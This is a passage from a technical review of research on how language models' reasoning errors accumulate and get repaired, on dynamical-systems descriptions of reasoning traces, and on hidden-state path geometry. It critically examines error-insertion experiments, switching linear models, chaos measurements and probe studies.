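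All the error rates in the table are invented. The figure of 90 key tokens comes from a measurement on ordinary text, where about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. Those aren't necessarily the tokens where a mathematical solution goes wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

They also assume that k grows more slowly than the length of the text, which would prevent exponential decay. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the trace, the chance of success in the second row would fall from 40% at 1,000 tokens to 0.01% at 10,000.

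### Do past errors cause new ones?

To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so adding the right number to a wrong total still counted as correct.

Almost all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. If the error rate had been constant, failing that often would have required errors in at least 4.5% of turns, far more than on the first turn.

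This decline could come from the length of the text rather than from past errors, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a long, correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. This may be because models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

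Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is good evidence that they can ignore wrong answers from previous turns. It is weaker evidence about errors within one reasoning trace, where the earlier reasoning stays in the input. In these tests, the software removed the thinking text from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers.

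### Longer procedures

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Under the equal-risk formula, 63% accuracy after 5 steps implies an error rate of about 9% per step, and accuracy after 95 steps would be only 0.015%.

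This comparison can't refute the formula, because the average combines very different models. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 99.9% per step, another has 80%, and both follow the formula exactly. Their average accuracy would fall only from 66% at 5 steps to 45% at 95, because the better model hardly declines. Some failures also weren't calculation errors, since 43% of the incorrect responses at 95 steps contained no readable answer.

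Panda and colleagues report that models rarely recovered after a wrong first answer. Counting correct later answers raised accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. But the prompt asked for a single answer, so this is weak evidence about repairs made before the model answered. In seven of the ten models that usually showed their steps, 12% to 20% of examples had a wrong step but a right answer. Not all of these are repairs, since later steps may never have used the wrong value, and the check could count a rough approximation as an error.

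On puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping neighbours, accuracy fell faster with length than the equal-risk formula predicts. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. A constant error rate fitted to the 10-move result predicts 47% at 30 moves. They also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, and fitted an error rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points per move. However, the model also had to find the moves, and longer solutions are harder to find, so some of the decline may come from the search rather than from accumulated errors.

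### Recovery from inserted errors

The most direct way to test whether a model repairs errors is to put an error into a partial solution and let the model continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as a decimal point or an arithmetic operation, and the first model finished the solution.

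| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, unaltered | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
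| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Assuming that models never repair errors is a fair approximation for the three smallest models on GSM8K, but it is badly wrong for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 recovered in many cases, even without special training for long reasoning. The style of the text also affected QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 24% when it continued altered beginnings written by another model and 66% when it continued its own altered beginnings.

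Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, similarly found that small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when arithmetic errors were inserted, while larger models lost much less. But *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that short, irrelevant passages distracted larger models more than smaller ones.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence of repair. They edited traces from nine open-weight reasoning models in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or text from Wikipedia. They made each edit at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through the trace, then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, a majority of continuations were correct for nearly every problem. Edits near the beginning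 did more harm, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least well.

Repairing errors took extra tokens. After a wrong step, traces became 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models and almost five times as long in the other. The models expressed doubt more often just after an edit. When "Wait" was added after a wrong step, the share of problems with mostly correct answers rose by less than 1 percentage point. When it was added after the start of an unrelated trace, that share rose by 7 to 21 points. "Wait" seems to help most when the model has lost track of the problem.

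These results probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes:

- The test included only problems that all nine models had already solved.
- Counting majorities hides moderate losses. If the chance of success fell from 100% to 80%, about 94% of problems would still have a correct majority.
- Some inserted errors may not have been errors. The paper's example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem.
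- Another model wrote the wrong steps, and Silver and colleagues warn that such errors may be unusually easy to notice.

A model assigned its own errors enough probability to generate them, so it may be less likely to correct them. Models sometimes recover from these errors too, as they did in about a third of the traces with a cliff token.

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software, offer some evidence from outside mathematics. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 55% of errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model completed only 16% of recoveries unaided. That benchmark distinguishes correcting an error from recovering completely, and some models often corrected errors but never recovered completely.

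### Wrong assumptions that persist

Some errors survive repeated checking. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 484 failed solutions to hard mathematics problems by four open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. It found thinking traps, early wrong assumptions that the model built on instead of revising, in 89% of the solutions. About 44% of the traps occurred in the first fifth of the trace.

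The researchers looked only at failures, so the 89% leaves out every case in which a model made a wrong assumption, revised it and succeeded. It therefore doesn't measure how often models fail to repair wrong assumptions. The traps were also located by a language model that had been given the correct answer, which makes a fatal assumption easier to recognise than it would be while solving the problem.

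They then compared restarting at the trap with continuing from a later point where the model had tried to check its work. For gpt-oss-20b, restarting at the trap succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% from the later points and 4.3% from random ones. But in failed traces, the probability of success falls on average as the text gets longer, so restarting earlier would usually do better even if the restart point were chosen without regard to the trap.

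Restarts at fixed points are a more informative comparison, and they suggest that finding the wrong assumption helps only modestly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 56.4% accuracy when it restarted at predicted traps, compared with 52.7% to 54.1% when it restarted a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 73.9% with restarts at predicted traps and 72.6% to 73.1% with restarts at the fixed points.

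Traps also make it harder to tell whether length causes failure. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong traces were longer mainly because the model kept writing after its first serious mistake, so the extra length in those cases was a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### A model with both error and repair

A simple model can include repair by treating a solution as either on track or off track. At each step, a solution that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. If p_t is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

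p_{t+1} = (1 − e) p_t + r (1 − p_t).

For a solution that starts on track, this gives

p_t = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] (1 − e − r)^t.

If a model repairs errors at any rate r above zero, accuracy settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table uses an error rate e of 1% per step.

| Repair rate per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
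| 0.1% | 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 4% | 92% | 80% | 80% |

Repairing errors hardly matters in a short solution but largely determines the result of a long one. If each step has a 4% chance of repairing an error, the error lasts 25 steps on average, so even slow repair can be enough in a long solution.

A further step raises accuracy only if r(1 − p) exceeds ep. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies the same condition to a model that revises an existing answer. When accuracy p is 75%, the repair rate r must be more than three times the error rate e, and when p is 95%, more than nineteen times. In one of the paper's experiments, a Llama model saw another model's solution before answering again. It corrected 40% of its wrong answers and spoiled 27% of its right ones. Because most of its answers had been right, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

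The two-state model can reproduce the results for inserted errors. If 50 steps remain after the error, DeepSeek-R1's GSM8K scores correspond to an error rate of 0.2% and a repair rate of 5%. For Llama 3.3, the rates are 0.1% and 1.2%. On these figures, the two models differ much more in how often they repair errors than in how often they make them. But two adjustable rates can match almost any two scores, and the models don't write the same number of steps.

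In the language models they tested, von Recum and colleagues found that errors did less damage when introduced later. The two-state model predicts the opposite, because late errors leave less time for repair. With DeepSeek-R1's rates, it predicts that 89% of solutions would recover from an error with 50 steps left, but only 22% with five left. The two-state model treats every off-track solution as equally bad, even though most of a correct solution is still in the text after a late error.

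Constant rates also can't account for self-conditioning, where past errors raise the error rate, or for some wrong answers being much harder to repair than others. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) compared wrong answers that stayed the same across a model's recent checkpoints with wrong answers that kept changing. Short continuations corrected 10% of the persistent answers and 31% of the changing ones for a Qwen3 model, and 5% and 28% for a DeepSeek model. Persistent errors may be harder to repair because the text reinforces them, or because they occur on harder problems.

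A small extension combines repair with traps. The total error rate stays at 1% per step, but errors are now of two kinds. Slips occur at a rate of 0.9% and have a 10% chance of repair at each later step. Wrong assumptions occur at a rate of 0.1%, and the model never revises them. Accuracy is then 84% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000, because unrepaired slips soon level off while wrong assumptions keep adding up. These rates are invented, but they show how a model can correct most of its errors and still become less reliable with length.

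Errors can still add up when each step is checked before the next one begins. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) analyses a procedure that retries a step until its result passes a check. More retries make the model less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't make the accepted results more accurate. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and nothing later repairs them, a 100-step solution again has a 37% chance of being free of errors.

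## Can reasoning be described as a dynamical system?

The two-state model of error and repair is a small dynamical system in which a solution moves between the two states according to fixed rules. Other researchers apply the same idea to hidden states, using terms from physics such as attractor, regime and chaos. These terms have definite meanings, so researchers can check whether traces fit them.

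### A ball in a landscape of two valleys

A ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them is a simple dynamical system. The ball's position is the state. The transition rule gives the next position from the current one, and here it moves the ball downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. Noise is random movement, as if someone kept shaking the ground. Without noise, the ball settles at the bottom of one valley. Each bottom is an attractor because nearby states move towards it, so the ball returns after a small push.

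Suppose noise of strength D pushes a ball around a landscape whose height at position x is U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The valleys are at −1 and 1, and the hilltop at 0 is 0.25 higher. The long-run chance of finding the ball near x is proportional to exp(−U(x)/D). With D = 0.05, the ball is about 148 times as likely to be near a given valley bottom as near the hilltop. The rate of crossings between valleys is proportional to exp(−0.25/D), so halving D to 0.025 makes crossings about 148 times rarer. A system that stays near one attractor for a long time and then suddenly crosses to another is called metastable.

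A regime is a period during which one transition rule applies. If a wind starts to blow, the ball follows a different rule, even if its position and the landscape are the same. A system can therefore switch regimes without having any valleys, or have two valleys and follow one rule throughout. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for conditions such as structured reasoning, repetitive output and noisy sampling.

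### State, time step and memory

To treat a reasoning trace as a dynamical system, researchers must choose what counts as the state, how long one step lasts, and how much of the past the update rule can use.

The full text is always a sufficient state, because the model computes the next token's probabilities from it. But the text only grows, so it can never return to an earlier state, and an attractor would have no meaning. Researchers therefore use a smaller state, such as the hidden state at one token and layer, or a label for the type of step. This state can recur, but it may leave out information that affects the next step. Similarly, a ball's position alone doesn't determine whether it will get over a hill, because that also depends on its speed.

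The time step matters too. The wrong "7" in the factoring example is a single token, so a model that treats each sentence as one step would not show exactly when it appeared.

A process is Markov if the next state depends only on the present one. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) points out that a process with a memory of k steps becomes Markov if we treat the last k states as a single state. But the number of these combined states grows quickly with k. With five types of step and a memory of ten steps, there are almost ten million.

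Depending only on the previous step doesn't limit a model if its state can hold all the relevant information. *Deep Thinking by Markov Chain of Continuous Thoughts* (2025) describes a model designed this way, in which each "thought" is a set of vectors computed from the previous one. In one test, the model had to copy numbers from a randomly chosen earlier step. With 16 steps, its choices were spread across all the earlier ones. An ordinary transformer doesn't need to store its history in the latest hidden state, because attention can retrieve it from anywhere in the prefix. The latest hidden state is therefore not the full state, which is the main objection to most of the models below.

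The success probability is a martingale, so if it is the state, it can't have an attractor at, say, 70%. It may stay there for a while if the next tokens hardly matter, but it doesn't tend to return once it leaves. A solution in a "failing" state already has a low chance of success, and on average that chance doesn't fall further.

### Easy steps, hard steps and search

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu et al., 2025) models a solution as a random walk between logical assertions, such as sentences or equations. The assertions form clusters, with easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connecting assertions within a cluster and hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, leading from one cluster to another. There are few hard steps, and the walk takes each one with a probability proportional to a small parameter ε.

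With K clusters of about M assertions each, the expected time to reach the goal is roughly KM/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk visits the assertions in a cluster about equally often, so it spends about 1/M of its time at one with an exit. On each such visit, it leaves with a probability of about ε. Suppose a cluster has 100 assertions, only one of them has an exit, and the walk takes that exit once in 1,000 visits. Leaving the cluster then takes about 100,000 steps, and the walk has to do this about K times. No real trace is that long, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how the time depends on K, M and ε.

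To look for the hard steps, the paper's search procedure starts several walks from the same assertion and runs them long enough to map the cluster. It then continues the walks until they leave the mapped area and records each exit as a hard step. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough repetitions from different starting points, the procedure very probably finds all the hard steps. Making those steps more likely, up to a limit, shortens the expected solution time by the same factor.

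The whole search takes about as many steps as solving one problem without it, so the benefit comes on later problems that share the same network of assertions.

Making every improbable step more likely would not work, because many improbable steps stay within a cluster. This resembles the finding that many high-entropy tokens only change the wording. Kim and colleagues also prove that local information isn't enough to distinguish improbable steps within a cluster from the hard steps that lead to another one, since the two can look identical from nearby. They consider a task whose answer depends only on the hard steps in a solution. Even when the learner can examine the solution and everything within a limited number of steps of it, including the probabilities, no gradient-based method with a polynomial number of queries does meaningfully better than guessing.

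Kim and colleagues call this a toy model, and it makes strong assumptions. The next assertion depends only on the current one, so the walk can keep repeating the same assertions, while a real language model has its earlier attempts in its context. The network also contains no false steps, and the walk is certain to reach the goal eventually. The theory can therefore explain why a solution takes a long time or runs out of tokens, but not why a model confidently gives a wrong answer.

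A Markov chain can also help explain when written steps are useful. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, ask how many worked examples a model needs in its prompt, assuming that it only counts which state most often follows which. Suppose there are two states, and each step leads to the expected one 80% of the time. After five steps, the final state is the expected one only 54% of the time. A model shown only the start and end of each example therefore needs about 60 times as many observations to detect the pattern as a model shown a single step.

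If every step follows the same rule, an example with T written steps provides T observations of that rule, so the number of examples needed falls roughly as 1/T. This advantage disappears if the steps follow different rules. Experiments on artificial tasks agree with the predictions, though the theory replaces the language model with a simple counter.

### The switching linear model

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fit a model with regimes to actual hidden states. Their equation is

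h_{t+1} = h_t + V(M_z Vᵀh_t + b_z) + ε_t.

- h_t is the final-layer hidden state at the end of sentence t. In most of the models, it has at least 2,048 numbers.
- V contains 40 directions in which the hidden states vary a lot, which the researchers found by principal component analysis. Vᵀh_t gives the position along those directions, and multiplying by V turns a 40-number result back into a full-length vector.
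- z is the current regime, one of four. A table of probabilities determines which regime comes next.
- M_z is a 40 × 40 matrix that makes the movement depend on the current position, and b_z is a constant push. Each regime has its own.
- ε_t is random noise, whose size and shape also depend on the regime.

The data came from eight open models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, answering mostly commonsense questions and grade-school mathematics problems. The dataset contained about 9,800 traces and 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions, or about four transitions per trace. These traces are much shorter than those of current reasoning models, which run to thousands of tokens.

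Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear rule to all the transitions. Its errors fell into clusters, and Carson and Reisizadeh treated four clusters as the four regimes. They suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking down the problem, exploring, combining results and getting stuck in a failing loop.

They measure the fit by R², the share of the variance in the next hidden state that the prediction explains. It was about 0.51 for the single linear rule and 0.68 for the switching model on new traces. However, it isn't clear that both figures refer to the same space. The linear rule predicts the full hidden state. The switching model's formula does too, but the paper elsewhere describes the model's R² as a score for the 40-dimensional projection. Those 40 directions hold only about half the variance, so a score for the projection would ignore the other half.

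A second experiment gives a fairer comparison, because it changes one part of the model at a time.

| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, all directions | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, 40 directions, constant push only | 0.35 |
| Single linear rule, all directions | 0.51 |

With the number of directions fixed at 40, adding regimes raised R² by 0.16, almost the same as the increase from 0.51 to 0.68.

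That gain may still be too high, depending on how the researchers assigned the regimes. They define each regime's probability using only the hidden states so far, but they compute it with the forward–backward algorithm, which normally uses later states as well. Labels chosen after the fact can make pure noise look predictable. For example, if a ball jumps left or right at random, with normally distributed jumps, labeling each jump "left" or "right" after seeing it and predicting the average jump for that label gives an R² of 0.64. In 40 dimensions the effect would be much smaller, unless a few directions accounted for most of the variance.

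Carson and Reisizadeh fitted the model to predict the next hidden state, not whether the answer is correct. A high R² therefore doesn't mean the model captures what makes a solution succeed. The two factoring traces differ in one digit, and the model might represent them almost identically.

A separate experiment on false beliefs tested whether the dynamical system could forecast an outcome. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B wrote about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each, some with inserted prompts promoting misinformation. A version of the system with three regimes predicted whether the language model would end up accepting the false claim with 88% and 85% accuracy, compared with 68% and 65% for a small recurrent network. But the inserted prompts caused many of the changes, so a forecast could do well just by detecting whether a trace contained them. A better test would be to predict which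 of several traces from the same prompt will change.

The fitted rule also transferred poorly between models. When trained on Llama-2-70B's solutions to GSM8K problems, it had an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 on the same model with another task, and 0.48 on the same task with Mistral-7B. The rule seems to describe a particular model more than reasoning in general.

### Small changes and chaos

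A system is chaotic if its movement stays within bounds but tiny differences in starting point grow exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the rate of this growth. If two paths start a distance d(0) apart, the distance between them after t steps is about d(0)e^{λt}. With λ = 0.1 per token, the distance grows tenfold every 23 tokens.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for such growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added a tiny random change to the vectors that represent the prompt at the bottom of the network, then ran the model with greedy decoding. In about 90% of pairs, the changed and unchanged runs began with identical text. During that stretch, the runs differed only in their hidden states, and the difference sometimes shrank. Once a token differed, the traces quickly separated.

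This pattern doesn't give a reliable Lyapunov exponent, because the result depends on which stretch the researchers measure. The measured exponent can be negative before the first token that differs between the two texts. At that token the distance jumps, and it soon reaches its maximum. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust global estimate, and instead report how many tokens the model writes before the texts first differ.

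The delay could have two explanations. In a chaotic system, the hidden difference would grow until it was large enough to change a token. Alternatively, the difference might stay small until the model reached two tokens that were almost tied, as in the rounding experiments. Making the initial change to the prompt ten times smaller could distinguish between these explanations. This should delay the split by a fixed number of additional tokens if the difference grows exponentially, but make the average delay about ten times longer if the split depends on a near tie.

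An experiment by Jaca and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They let each token attend only to the most recent text. With very short windows, the two runs split almost immediately, and with long ones they split after a delay. With intermediate windows, they never split, because the altered prompt left the window while the texts were still identical. If the difference could grow by itself, it should have survived in the hidden states of the tokens still in the window. The experiment also confirms that attention carries the effect of the change forward.

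The evidence for chaos also depends on greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.6, the last layer lost the geometric structure that Jaca and colleagues had taken as a sign of low-dimensional chaos. The experiments with number formats also showed that the text can change without changing the answer.

A language model can be modified so that dynamical systems theory does apply to it. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) gave a model a fixed prompt followed by a single vector. Instead of choosing a token, the model averaged the vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and this average replaced the previous vector. Because the text doesn't grow, that vector is the system's complete state.

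This loop either settled into a repeating cycle or moved chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a constant vector added inside the network. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, Jones proved that some of the repeating cycles are attractors. He also used the model's derivatives to predict how long the loop would stay near a place where a cycle had just disappeared. He fixed the predictions before running the tests, and 42 of 48 were right to within one pass of the cycle. Jones notes that ordinary generation, with its growing context, is a different system, so these results don't apply to written traces.

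Other studies use the same terms for weaker measurements. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane et al., 2026) studied small models that reason in six vectors. Its "Lyapunov sensitivity" is the logarithm of the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's length. This uses only one path, so it doesn't measure whether nearby paths separate. Two balls that roll down a slope side by side and gain speed would each get a positive score, although the distance between them never changes.

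### Do clusters behave like attractors?

Carson and Reisizadeh interpret their four clusters as basins, like the valleys in the landscape. But in the two-valley system the ball's positions cluster, while their clusters are in the errors of the linear rule, meaning the part of each movement that the rule failed to predict. Such clusters could suggest different transition rules, but they don't show that the hidden state stays in one place or returns to it.

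They also removed all transitions shorter than a fixed threshold, to reduce what they call jitter. A state that has settled near an attractor makes mostly small movements, so this filter removes much of the evidence of an attractor. The remaining movements are mainly large, which makes a path look more like a series of jumps. With about four transitions left per trace, there is also little chance of seeing the state leave a region and come back.

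In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) grouped reasoning steps from three small models into five clusters and estimated the probability of moving from each cluster to every other. They described each step with 64 numbers computed from its token vectors and those of all earlier steps. Because of how they added these up, none of the 64 numbers can decrease during a trace, so the clusters may mostly reflect how much the model has already written.

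The researchers labelled the clusters by reading their contents. For one set of social questions, the cluster called "answer synthesis" comes third on average and "scenario description" fourth, even though a solution would normally describe the scenario before synthesizing an answer. The table of probabilities may still be a useful summary of the traces, but it doesn't show that the clusters are attractors.

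Another problem with the landscape picture is that reasoning usually has a direction, from the problem to the answer, whereas a ball that moves in a fixed landscape for long enough crosses the hill equally often in both directions. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* acknowledges that reasoning chains don't generally have this balance. A trace also ends, often long before it could settle into any long-run distribution. The formula exp(−U/D) therefore can't give the depth of a valley from how often the hidden states visit it.

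### Telling a regime from a label

In the most thorough tests so far, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted switching models to the hidden states of four base models and their reasoning versions, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*). On GSM8K problems that both versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved, a regime lasted an average of 8.7 sentences in the reasoning version and 2.9 in the base version.

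Shuffling the sentences shortened the regimes and made the switching model predict worse than a single linear rule, so sentence order matters. But shuffling would also destroy the order of a path that moves smoothly from start to finish. Cutting such a path into five pieces would produce labels that each last a long time, even if the rule never changed. A better comparison would use artificial traces generated from the single linear rule.

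With the sentences in their real order, regimes improved R² by only 0.04 to 0.12 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and by less for the reasoning version than for the base version in all six comparisons. So switching didn't explain more of the movement when regimes lasted longer.

In another test, the researchers assigned the fitted rules to the wrong sentences, and the predictions became much worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had inferred each regime from the whole trace, including the next state. The random jumps labelled "left" and "right" would also pass this test, since swapping their labels at random would ruin the predictions even though the jumps had no regimes.

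Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether one step of memory was enough. If there are two regimes and each continues with a probability of 90%, the chance of being in the same regime two steps later should be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A measured value of 88% would mean that the current label leaves out something about the past. The reasoning models mostly passed a test of this kind. However, the labels came from a model that already assumed one-step memory. The test also covers only the labels, so it doesn't establish that the label and current hidden state together contain everything relevant from the prefix.

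The number of regimes is also uncertain. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into two identical copies leaves the fit unchanged. If a regime continues 90% of the time and the model picks either copy at random, each copy seems to continue only 45% of the time. When they projected the traces onto principal components, as Carson and Reisizadeh did, the traces tended to break into more and shorter regimes.

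A convincing test would infer the regime only from the text so far, use it to predict later hidden states in new traces, and compare those predictions with those of a single rule that can use the last several hidden states. If the single rule predicts equally well, the regime was probably only supplying information from earlier hidden states. If the regime still improves prediction, and does so with different projections, it is more likely to reflect a real change of rule.

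Regime lengths provide another test, because in a Markov model the chance of leaving a regime doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. Regimes last 8.7 sentences on average, so that chance is about 11.5% per sentence, and about 9% of regimes should last more than 20 sentences, excluding those cut off by the end of the trace. If the labels only mark the beginning, middle and end of a solution, regimes should instead be longer in longer traces. A regime is an attractor only if the hidden state also returns to it after being pushed away.

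Harrasse and colleagues used regimes to choose between partial solutions. They sampled four beginnings of each solution, kept the one with the best score and generated further attempts. This was more accurate than a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the average gain across all 12 was 4.5 points. But each comparison had only 18 to 50 problems, and the gain can't be credited to regimes alone because the score also included other measures of the hidden states.

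Even if regimes are real, knowing the regime can't predict the final outcome better than the prefix's exact success probability, which already takes everything in the prefix into account. But it could help estimate that probability with less compute, or predict how much the probability will change. For example, two prefixes might each have a 50% chance of success, but one ends in the middle of a routine calculation and the other ends just before the model chooses a method. If regimes are real and matter for the answer, they should help distinguish these cases before the model writes the next sentence.

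## Do correct and incorrect solutions follow different paths through hidden-state space?

Researchers can measure the shape of the path that a model's hidden states trace, instead of fitting a transition rule to those states. If the path wanders or stalls in failing solutions but moves steadily in successful ones, simple geometric measurements might reveal a failure before the model answers.

### Measuring a path

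Four points in a plane are enough to define the measures, although real hidden states have thousands of dimensions. For example, a path might go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 4) to (6, 4).

- **Path length** is the sum of the step lengths, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.
- **Displacement** is the straight-line distance from start to end, √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2.
- **Directness**, or straightness, is displacement divided by path length, here 0.72. A straight path scores 1.
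- **Direction change** is the angle between one step and the next. This path turns 90° left and then 90° right.
- **Menger curvature** is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points. For both sets of three points here, R is 2.5 and the curvature is 0.4.

Researchers also call the change from one point to the next the velocity. The velocities here are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 0).

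If the last step went left instead, the path would end at (0, 4). Its length, the size of its turns and its curvature would stay the same, but its displacement would fall to 4 and its directness to 0.4. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature but leaves the angles and directness unchanged, so a path with larger steps counts as less curved even if it makes the same turns.

The number of steps also affects these measures. A random walk of T steps in many dimensions has a directness of about 1/√T, which is 10% after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found that harder problems had less direct paths, but the relationship reversed once they corrected for length.

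### Logical form, topic and language

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that an argument's topic shapes the position of the hidden states, while its logical form shapes how they change between steps. To separate the two, they had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They fed the texts to six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each step.

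They then measured how similar the paths were for texts that shared a logical form, a topic or a language. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B, using cosine similarity for position and velocity and correlation for curvature. Results for the other models were similar.

| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
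| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logical form, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Texts with the same logical form had the most similar velocity and curvature, although their velocity similarity was only 0.17. The evidence that topic shapes position is much weaker. Language had by far the largest effect on position, and texts on the same topic were barely closer in position than texts with the same logical form. The similarity of 0.30 between texts on the same topic may itself come mostly from language, because about a quarter of those pairs also share a language, and at a similarity of 0.85 they would contribute about 0.2.

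Sentence length, rather than logic, may also explain part of the curvature result. Versions of the same argument probably have short and long sentences in the same places, so their steps could have similar relative sizes. Menger curvature depends on step size, so the curvatures would match too. Shuffling the steps would remove this match along with the logical order. A better control would use arguments with different logic but the same pattern of sentence lengths.

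Zhou and colleagues also describe reasoning as a smooth flow, but a smooth curve can pass through any finite series of points, so the measured states can't confirm this. The experiment doesn't compare successful and failed solutions. The models only read texts that GPT-5 wrote, and the researchers say they can't relate their measures to accuracy. A right and a wrong solution can have the same logical form, as the two factorisations of 1,092 did.

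### Early steps alike, late steps different

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, compared correct and incorrect solutions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Instruct version and one trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They prompted each model to begin its steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before its final answer. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before each of these markers. They used greedy decoding, so each model wrote one solution per problem.

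For each step number, a probe was trained to distinguish that step's hidden states from those of all other steps. The probe for step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer, and the probe for step 2 reached that accuracy by the second layer. Later steps became separable only at deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy began between 58% and 77%, depending on the version, and passed 90% only after layer 6.

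Probes trained on one version of the model were usually more than 90% accurate on the others. When the Instruct version solved problems without a required format, the probes were 83% to 93% accurate at the best layer. Probes trained on shuffled step labels reached only 59%.

The hidden states for each step therefore occupy separable regions, though some of this separation is expected. The state before step 1 comes at the end of the prompt, where the wording is the same for every problem, and a model about to write "Step 4" has to track the step number. The results without a required format make it less likely that the probes depend on the step markers, but the probes could still be detecting how much text the model has written rather than how much of the problem it has solved.

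The researchers compared the paths of correct and incorrect solutions by measuring the distance between successive states in the final layer. The table gives the averages for the Instruct version on GSM8K.

| Movement between markers | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

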